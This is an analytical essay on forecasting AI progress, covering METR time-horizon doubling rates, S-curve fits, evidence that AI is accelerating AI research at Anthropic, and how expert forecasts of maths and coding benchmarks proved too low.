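Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that "a month of work" measures difficulty in the way that "an hour of work" does. An hour of debugging is very hard to split among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to split, but the parts keep affecting each other. A month-long project, such as building an online shop, often benefits from being split, because one person can build the checkout page while another builds the stock list. A project that takes years of work nearly always has a team.

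Most very long software projects may therefore be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. Cotra compares them to a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred thirty-second tasks. In the extreme case, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies acting as managers and others as workers. Its time horizon would go from 80 hours to near infinity without a comparable jump in ability.

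Cotra thinks dividing a long project into pieces for AI agents probably won't fully work. People on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that written instructions don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough to do without that sense might take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient, and can keep far more detailed records than a human team would bother with.

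This matters for the growth rate because a doubling time treats early and late doublings as equal steps. If projects longer than a few weeks can mostly be split into shorter tasks, going from one month to two adds much less difficulty than going from one hour to two. The horizon could then appear to grow faster and faster even if the models kept improving at the same pace. METR also excludes work that divides easily, so fewer tasks will qualify as the lengths it needs increase. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that ten people can finish in a week would then count as one week of work rather than ten weeks.

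### What happens on real work

Naam argues that the focus on the benchmark misses a larger problem, which is that AI does far worse on AI companies' actual work. The gaps reported earlier, 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google, compare the companies' internal 80% horizons with projections for the same models. Naam bases those projections on ECI scores because METR has no measured horizons for these models.

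A second comparison uses the best models from any company on 1 September 2026, for which Naam projects an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers choosing clear-cut tasks because they need ones that a program can mark right or wrong.

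The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that researchers had handed to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that agents now finish 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours. In March, they finished 23%.

A 46% success rate on tasks of about three hours means that the 50% horizon is a little over two hours. The 80% horizon is shorter, by a factor of four if success falls steeply as tasks get longer and by a factor of ten if it falls as gently as it did for Claude Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon is then between about 13 and 36 minutes, and Naam's 12 minutes is at the edge of that range. So his estimate of the level is believable, but it depends partly on using an 80% success threshold. At 50%, the gap would still be enormous, but the projected horizon of the best models would be roughly 45 to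 60 times OpenAI's internal one instead of 133 times.

Naam's claim that OpenAI's internal horizon is also growing much more slowly than the projections looks weaker. Going from 23% to 46% nearly triples the odds of success. With the steep curve, this means the 50% horizon doubled 1.5 times in seven or eight months, or about once every five months. With the gentle curve, it doubled 2.5 times, or about once every three months. Either rate is close to METR's trend. Two percentages can't establish a growth rate, especially when researchers may be handing over harder work than they did in March, but they aren't evidence that progress on real tasks has stalled.

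One of the three objections from critics that Naam addresses in an addendum is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the projection. At 4.2 points per doubling, a 33-fold gap is about 21 points, or a year and a half of progress at the usual rate. The conversion could easily be off by a few points, but an error of 21 points would be surprising.

Another possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has almost no Anthropic data, and he criticises the company for publishing less than its rivals. To close a 33-fold gap, Anthropic's agents would have to be five doublings ahead on real work, which is 18 months at the faster rate. The public models show little sign of such a lead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and four others, on work that Epoch AI needed done. None met the standard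 Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though the Anthropic and OpenAI models top Epoch AI's own index.

The third objection is that some tasks researchers give agents may be impossible, such as finding a bug that isn't there. This could greatly lower the 80% horizon. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which halves its 80% horizon if the success curve is steep. If one in five is impossible, no agent can exceed 80% on tasks of any length. But a constant share of impossible tasks lowers the horizon by the same proportion every month, so it could explain why the horizon is short but not why it grows slowly.

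OpenAI's September report adds a qualification that favours Naam. In the preceding six months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The report also excluded tasks with unclear outcomes and used an AI classifier to decide which of the others had succeeded.

The averages hide big differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If both kinds of task took people equally long, the agents' horizon for the checks would be about 11 times their horizon for the coding, a gap of about three and a half doublings.

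In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues found that the time horizon kept growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this contrast with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This works well in maths and coding, where a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

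Good evidence supports a steady doubling time for checkable software tasks, but the companies' data on AI work in general are too new and patchy to show any constant rate.

### Is the latest AI 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4?

Large multiples like this usually come from extrapolating from a doubling time. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. By late November 2026, 44 months later, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have doubled 12.3 times, making it 5,000 times as long. With a seven-month doubling time the multiple is about 80, and with METR's 89 days it is about 35,000, more than 400 times as large.

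Measurements don't extend to a horizon 5,000 times as long as GPT-4's. GPT-4's was 3.5 minutes, so that would be 292 hours, more than seven working weeks. With its January tasks, METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, about 270 times GPT-4's. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about 200 times GPT-4's. The starting point is also uncertain. METR estimated 5.4 minutes for the same version of GPT-4 before it changed the tasks, and using that figure would reduce any multiple by about a third. About three of the 12.3 doublings in a 5,000-fold increase would also fall below 30 minutes, in the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian identified.

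If a model does have a 292-hour horizon, how much better it is than GPT-4 depends on the job. The table uses the steep success curve.

| Length of task for a person | GPT-4 succeeds | Model with a 292-hour horizon succeeds | Times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 78% | almost 100% | 1.3 |
| 1 hour | 5.5% | 99.7% | 18 |
| 8 hours | 0.7% | 97% | 134 |
| 292 hours | 0.02% | 50% | 2,500 |

No row gives 5,000. Someone who mostly asks for one-minute jobs would mainly see fewer mistakes, while someone who hands over a day's programming would go from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

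## How long a constant growth rate can be expected to last

No physical quantity grows exponentially forever, so the doubling time of AI's time horizon must eventually lengthen. Past data are little help in predicting when. The growth rate can also rise before it falls, and there is evidence that it has risen at one leading company.

### Why an early S-curve passes for an exponential

Most people who expect a slowdown have the logistic S-curve in mind. As described earlier, its growth rate falls as the level x nears the ceiling L:

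r(1 − x/L)

Here r is the initial instantaneous growth rate, equal to ln 2 divided by the initial doubling time. The term in brackets slows growth, but only slightly at first, as the table shows.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Share of the initial growth rate left | Doubling time at that rate, if it began at 7 months | Months to the inflection point (7-month start) | Months to the inflection point (3.6-month start) |
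|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 7.1 months | 46 | 24 |
| 10% | 90% | 7.8 months | 22 | 11 |
| 25% | 75% | 9.3 months | 11 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 14 months | 0 | 0 |

When growth following an S-curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate is a tenth lower than at the start. Hardly anyone would notice the doubling time lengthen from 7 months to 7.8. The same slowdown would lengthen METR's long-run estimate from 196 days to 218, which is still inside the confidence interval for its original tasks. An exponential that started alongside the S-curve would be only 11% higher at that point, and METR's correction to its curve-fitting in March 2026 moved some recent estimates by more than that. Yet the S-curve would reach its inflection point in less than two years.

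Logistic growth slows gradually, so very precise data could detect the slowdown early. Other limits on growth give no early sign. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe one that has no effect until the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Below that point the curve is an exact exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements would reveal nothing about the ceiling. They also simulated two disease outbreaks in populations with different patterns of immunity and incubation. The case numbers matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. The adoption of new technologies may follow the same pattern if early enthusiasts have little in common with everyone else.

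Having plenty of data doesn't solve the problem. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated points from a known S-curve and refitted the curve as each new point arrived. The fit was still wrong with more than 40 points and became accurate only once the data began to level off.

According to Sandberg and colleagues, fitted S-curves also tend to underestimate the ceiling, putting it at about twice the current level and the inflection point close to the present. For a logistic curve these are the same mistake, since its inflection point is at half the ceiling. One paper from July 2020 used such a model to predict that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people worldwide in total, but by the following year the count was at least ten times that. Sandberg and colleagues usually advise treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound.

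### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published the best-known S-curve for AI, a logistic curve fitted to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. Such a fit would tend to put the inflection point around then whether or not growth was slowing.

Their S-curve follows the data closely. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Those figures only make sense in squared minutes, because the longest horizons in the data were a few hours. The typical error is therefore about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

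Measuring a curve's error in minutes or hours gives the newest models nearly all the weight. Suppose a curve is 20% too low for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, whose horizons METR then put at 5.4 and 138 minutes. It misses GPT-4 by 1.1 minutes and GPT-5 by 27.6. Squared, those misses are 1.2 and 762, so the same percentage error counts about 650 times as much for GPT-5. METR minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon, where the two misses count equally. A curve fitted to minutes can miss the early models by a large percentage and barely increase its total error. It mainly describes the last few models, and a couple of noisy doublings among them can easily look like the straight middle part of an S-curve.

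Ge and colleagues therefore judged METR's curve by a measure it had not been fitted to, and they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also note that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

Their second model gives a reason to expect a slowdown, which is more useful than a close fit. It splits a model's time horizon h into two abilities:

h = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

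B is the ability of the base model, which comes mostly from its size and training data. R is what a model gains from training to reason step by step before it answers, and it applies only to models with that training. γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. B and R each follow an S-curve over time.

When two quantities multiply, their growth rates roughly add. If each grows 5% a month, the product grows a little over 10%. So if one ability levels off just as the other starts growing quickly, their product can keep growing at much the same rate and look like a single exponential. Ge and colleagues think this happened with base ability and reasoning. They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough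 on the scale of reasoning.

The errors for this family of models show why ranking curves by fit can mislead. The two-part model has an error of 204, over seven times that of the single S-curve, even though setting γ₂ to zero would turn it into a single S-curve. A version with exponentials in place of S-curves has an error of 2,875, even though it could reproduce METR's curve, which has an error of 340. A more flexible model can't do worse than its own special case if both are fitted to the same target, but the two-part models were fitted to a different one, successes and failures on individual tasks.

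### What Claude Opus 4.6 refuted

The single S-curve conflicted with new data almost immediately. The curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, which it places in June 2025. METR's time-horizon estimates on either side of that date, 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, imply a ceiling between about three and five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

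That is a clear miss, though less clear than it looks, because METR had by then moved to its larger set of tasks. The ceiling would be between four and seven hours if rescaled to those tasks, and the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 falls inside that range. The 12-hour estimate was also higher than exponential growth would have predicted. Doubling every seven months would have taken GPT-5's 214 minutes to about six and a half hours by February.

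The two-part model agreed with METR's trend until the summer, so earlier data could not rule it out. Later data has so far gone against it, as METR's November update still showed exponential growth on tasks with checkable answers. These results don't test the more general claim that AI progress depends on a supply of new breakthroughs. Extending METR's straight line means assuming that breakthroughs will keep arriving, and Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether they will.

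### Calling the bend too early

Scott Alexander replied to the paper in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential ends, but objects when people use this to dismiss a trend without evidence that it is ending now. He ranks three cases in which forecasters predicted a levelling-off that didn't come.

Ge and colleagues rank first. Forecasts of solar power, which Alexander takes from a chart by A. E. Hoekstra, rank second. Every year they showed installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. The United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates rank third. They repeatedly showed the decline easing from about the date of the projection, while the actual rates kept dropping. South Korea's rate may finally have flattened last year, but Chile's and Colombia's are still falling.

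The solar forecasts come from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report, which presents its figures as scenarios based on stated assumptions about policy. A scenario in which governments adopt no new policies can be far too low even if no one misread a growth curve. It still misleads readers who take it as a prediction, as many did.

Alexander also gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that did level off. It rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. Ramjets topped out at about 3,500 km/h, nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record still stands. Ge and colleagues expect AI to follow this pattern. An engineer could have worked out the ramjet's limit, and an economist could have predicted that no government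 would fund the next step, but neither could have done so from the earlier speed records alone.

We can't learn how often such forecasts fail from a collection of failures. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that oil production in the United States would peak around 1970, and it did. He used the same method to predict a world peak between 1985 and 2000, but world production kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues note that people have been predicting an imminent world peak ever since. Oil is about as favourable a case as forecasters get, because there is plenty of data and the supply is certainly finite.

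### About as long again

Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for a trend that nobody understands. Under this law, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, its trend would probably last about another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within the next two.

The 22% follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted a years so far and will last D years in all. The fraction a/D is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend has at least b years left if D is at least a + b, which means that a/D is at most a/(a + b). So

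chance of at least b more years = a / (a + b)

With a = 7 and b = 2, the chance that the growth rate lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. The chance of lasting at least b more years is one half when b equals a, so the median is seven more years, which is where "as long again" comes from. The average under this formula is infinite, because the chance of an extremely long run shrinks too slowly.

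How long a constant growth rate can be expected to last depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander writes that a trend's age should be measured from when it last changed shape, and in METR's data the doubling time got shorter after 2023.

| Start of the trend | Years up to May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, the earliest date Alexander considers | 9 | 18% |
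| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% |
| Beginning of 2023 | 3.3 | 38% |
| Beginning of 2024 | 2.3 | 47% |

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people start asking how long a trend will last once it has become dramatic. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III proposed a similar rule in 1993. Sandberg and colleagues caution against applying it freely, but allow that it can be used to estimate the date of an inflection point when the starting date is known.

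A further difficulty is that each year of exponential growth uses up far more room than the last. On day 29, the lily that doubles daily covers half the pond. The default gives it a 1 in 30 chance of stopping within a day, but it will certainly stop, because the pond will be full. AI may have similar limits. If continuing the trend means doubling a budget every year, the annual budget will have to reach 128 times today's in seven years, whatever the last seven cost.

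Alexander could fairly answer that he reserves the default for ignorance, and that someone who can see the edge of the pond isn't ignorant. He puts understanding the process first, and reports that forecasters who model data centres and investment expect AI to keep scaling at its current rate for another few years. The default is most useful as a check on anyone who is sure that growth is about to slow but has no model of what will slow it. It gives little support to treating the current rate as fixed, since even 22% is a substantial chance of being wrong within two years. It also gives only the chance that the trend will change, and the change could be a speed-up.

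### Signs that the rate has risen

AI could speed up its own development by doing some of the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the extreme case, in which AI systems that can do all the work of AI research build better systems, which then do the research even better.

METR looked for early signs of this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were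 1.3 times or three times.

The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the speed-up is 1.4-fold. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offers for the difference between the two figures. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

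Much of the case for acceleration also depends on internal models, which the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), notes that the public models alone are compatible with an unchanged rate apart from a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. The acceleration becomes hard to dispute only when the internal models are included.

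METR is confident that faster growth in training computing didn't cause the speed-up. Its tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

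Google DeepMind's experience has been different, at least until recently. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said at the end of November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term there covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models, which is much broader than AI building its successor without human help.

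If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. The fact that AI contributes to progress is therefore not, by itself, evidence that progress is accelerating.

### If the acceleration compounds

The day after METR's report, Cotra (2026) worked out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster the researchers themselves must be for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its investigation.

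Capability depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast. If software had contributed twice as much as computing power to begin with, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

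Better software in turn takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing stays the same, output rises with the square root of the work, so tripling output takes nine times the work. The range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which brings the estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which offers some support, though people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence. Counting output can also easily overstate a speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from earlier in the year, reports that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. If coding had been half their work and nothing else got faster, the same kind of square-root model would give only 2.8 times as much research.

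If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, the growth rate keeps rising. Extrapolating on that assumption, Cotra reaches superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive, and it goes well beyond what METR measured. A year of growth at double the old rate could also come from a single step up to a new constant rate, and Cotra's reasoning implies that AI must keep giving researchers more help just to maintain that rate.

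Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research is much too weak. Each improvement in AI has to speed up research enough to make up for the next improvement being harder, and Naam estimates that the effect would need to be five to ten times stronger just for the loop to sustain itself. Part of his case, made in September, was that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's findings undercut that part, but not his point that research keeps getting harder.

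Even a strong feedback loop needn't make growth reach infinity at a fixed date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this can happen only if the time it takes to go round the loop once shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round takes equally long, growth can be superexponential and still be finite at every date.

A growth rate can also rise without a feedback loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026 up to the time of writing. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As the faster company became a larger share of the total, the total's growth rate moved towards tenfold. When any two exponentials with different growth rates are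 added, the growth rate of the sum rises in this way until the faster one dominates, and then it is nearly constant again.

### Right about the curve and still too slow

Someone who fully understands exponential growth can still be caught out when the growth rate rises, whatever the cause. In the earlier example, a one-hour time horizon doubles every seven months, and one forecaster extends the first year's gain as a straight line. Another correctly sees an exponential but assumes that its rate will hold. The last three columns give the true horizon if the rate rises after the first year, using METR's figure for all developers, its figure for Anthropic, and a rate that doubles again every year.

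| Year | Straight-line forecast | Constant-rate forecast | Rate rises once, to 1.4 times | Rate rises once, to twice | Rate doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 2 | 5.6 hours | 11 hours | 17 hours | 35 hours | 35 hours |
| 3 | 7.8 hours | 35 hours | 91 hours | 380 hours | about 4,100 hours |

If the growth rate stays constant, the straight-line forecast for year three is too low by a factor of 4.5. If the rate doubles once, the constant-rate forecast is too low by a factor of 11, so someone who understands exponential growth can make a larger error than exponential growth bias would cause at a constant rate. Even if the rate rises to only 1.4 times its original value, the constant-rate forecast is too low by a factor of 2.6. Using a log chart doesn't prevent this error, because extending a straight line on one assumes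 that the growth rate stays constant.

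## Whether forecasts of AI capability have been too slow, and why

Since 2021, most published forecasts of how well AI would do in maths and programming were too low. Many came from people who understand compounding and had prizes or reputations at stake. Forecasts of some other things, such as public concern about AI, were too high. Several of the best-documented low forecasts were far from a straight line, which counts against the popular argument that straight-line thinking made the forecasts too low.

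### The record before 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest with prize money for predicting AI's benchmark scores. The best model then scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary school pupils. Forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by mid-2025, but it had already reached 50.3% by the end of June 2022. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where they expected 57.1% by the same date and the top score was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on a third benchmark, which tested how well image-recognition systems resist attempts to fool them.

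On the success curve, the forecasters expected the odds of a correct answer on MATH to double, but the odds rose nearly 14-fold. Straight-line thinking can't explain much of that error, because the benchmark was only a few months old and there was almost no trend to extend.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, studied a later tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks in particular. In another tournament, in 2022, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025 (Williams, 2026, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*). Experts in the 2022 tournament were about as accurate overall as the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research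 Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions on AI and other risks.

Some early forecasts held up well. In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their estimates after the release of ChatGPT, which the media had called shocking, and judged them "just right" overall. AI was writing school essays by then, but it still couldn't fold laundry or win at Angry Birds.

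### The LEAP panel

The largest current record of AI forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 339 experts include leading AI scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the same questions.

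In the summer of 2025 the panel forecast scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score had risen from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. The table compares the median forecasts with a straight line that adds 18 points every ten months. The actual scores are from Todd.

| Date | Public | Experts | Straight line | Best actual score |
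|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 27% | 31% | 34% | 40% |
| September 2026 | not asked | not asked | 50% | 94% |
| End of 2027 | 38% | 55% | 78% | |
| End of 2030 | 50% | 75% | 100% (the ceiling) | |

The experts' forecasts are below the straight line at every date, by the most in the later years. Linear extrapolation would have been more accurate. The median expert saw only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years before then.

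The panel's written reasons help explain this. Some experts with low forecasts had seen the rise but thought that the fastest progress was over and that AI was approaching the flat end of an S-curve. Others doubted that language models could ever do advanced maths, or that companies would keep working on this benchmark.

Some of the rise to 94% in 2026 may come from corrections to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If each error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 58% on the old version. The comparison for the end of 2025 uses only the old version, and the experts' forecasts were too low there as well.

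AI models overtook the panel's forecasts for difficult programming problems even faster. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so the apparent five-year error reflects a difference of about three problems.

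### Compounding at the old rate

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, an achievement Todd dates to April. That estimate exceeded only the public's median, but nearly eight months of the year remained.

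These forecasts show clear signs that the experts expected compounding growth. AI had reached a horizon of 1.5 hours by April. Even if the rest of 2026 added as much as all previous years combined, the horizon would reach only 3 hours, but the experts forecast 3.4. A seven-month doubling time predicts their figure, while a 3.6-month doubling time gives 7.5 hours. On this question, the experts seem to have handled exponential growth correctly but used an outdated rate.

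Their longer-range forecast looks quite different. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. A straight line through the experts' figures for April and December 2026 reaches eight hours in September 2028. They therefore expected progress after 2026 to be slower than linear, which again suggests that they foresaw a slowdown. Medians on separate questions can come from different people, though, so it is possible that no individual expert held both views. If Naam's projection of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026 is right, AI has already passed eight hours, though nobody has measured this.

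### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with his own forecasts and those of several other groups. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

Todd's own forecasts were higher than most. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but by his figures AI reached 53% a year before that. He also predicted an 80% time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, which he considered on track. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within the range he gave and two were much too slow.

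His best-known miss may partly reflect a mix-up over dates. Todd writes that he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and the score was 94% by September. But LEAP asked for forecasts for the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and 32% is almost the same as the experts' median for 2025. If he was forecasting 2025, he was eight points too low. He forecast 97% for 2030, so he expected the benchmark to be nearly solved, but much later.

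Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue would reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. But Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies may prove too high.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest error in the record concerns open maths problems. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open maths problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

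In September 2026, OpenAI's system settled a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The result covers versions in which an outside force drives the fluid (*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, 2026), but most people mean the unforced version. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize for the problem, although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards it, said the problem "has apparently been settled". In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, Brune and van Erven (2026) list the unforced version among the problems since solved with AI's help. They also list the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in maths, which an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved in November.

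Long-range dates from such surveys were never very stable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found in 2023 that researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey held a year before.

In August and September 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). Todd put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

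Many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at an average of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

1 − e^(−t/25)

This gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The first two figures almost match the experts' medians, as if the experts expected AI to do about as well by 2030 as people had without it, though the match could be a coincidence. Some of the caution also came from the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and award.

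Others thought these problems differed in kind from anything AI had solved. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to any of them. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

A cruder forecast did better. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would overtake them at proving theorems by 2030. His audience took this for a joke because it extrapolated from two data points. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) calls the estimate conservative.

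### Cotra's January forecast

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That left 13 months for it to grow:

7-month doubling: 5 × 2^(13/7) ≈ 18 hours

3.6-month doubling: 5 × 2^(13/3.6) ≈ 61 hours

Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she explains that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster.

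| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Time horizon | Doubling time it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the previous year's gain | about 10 hours | none (linear) |
| Cotra's 20th percentile | 15 hours | 8.2 months |
| Long-run trend | 18 hours | 7 months |
| Cotra's median | 24 hours | 5.7 months |
| Cotra's 80th percentile | 40 hours | 4.3 months |
| Faster trend | 61 hours | 3.6 months |

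The straight-line forecast starts from o1's time horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024. Cotra's median is more than twice that forecast, so she was clearly assuming exponential growth. She erred by giving too little weight to the faster growth rate, which would put the result above even her 80th percentile.

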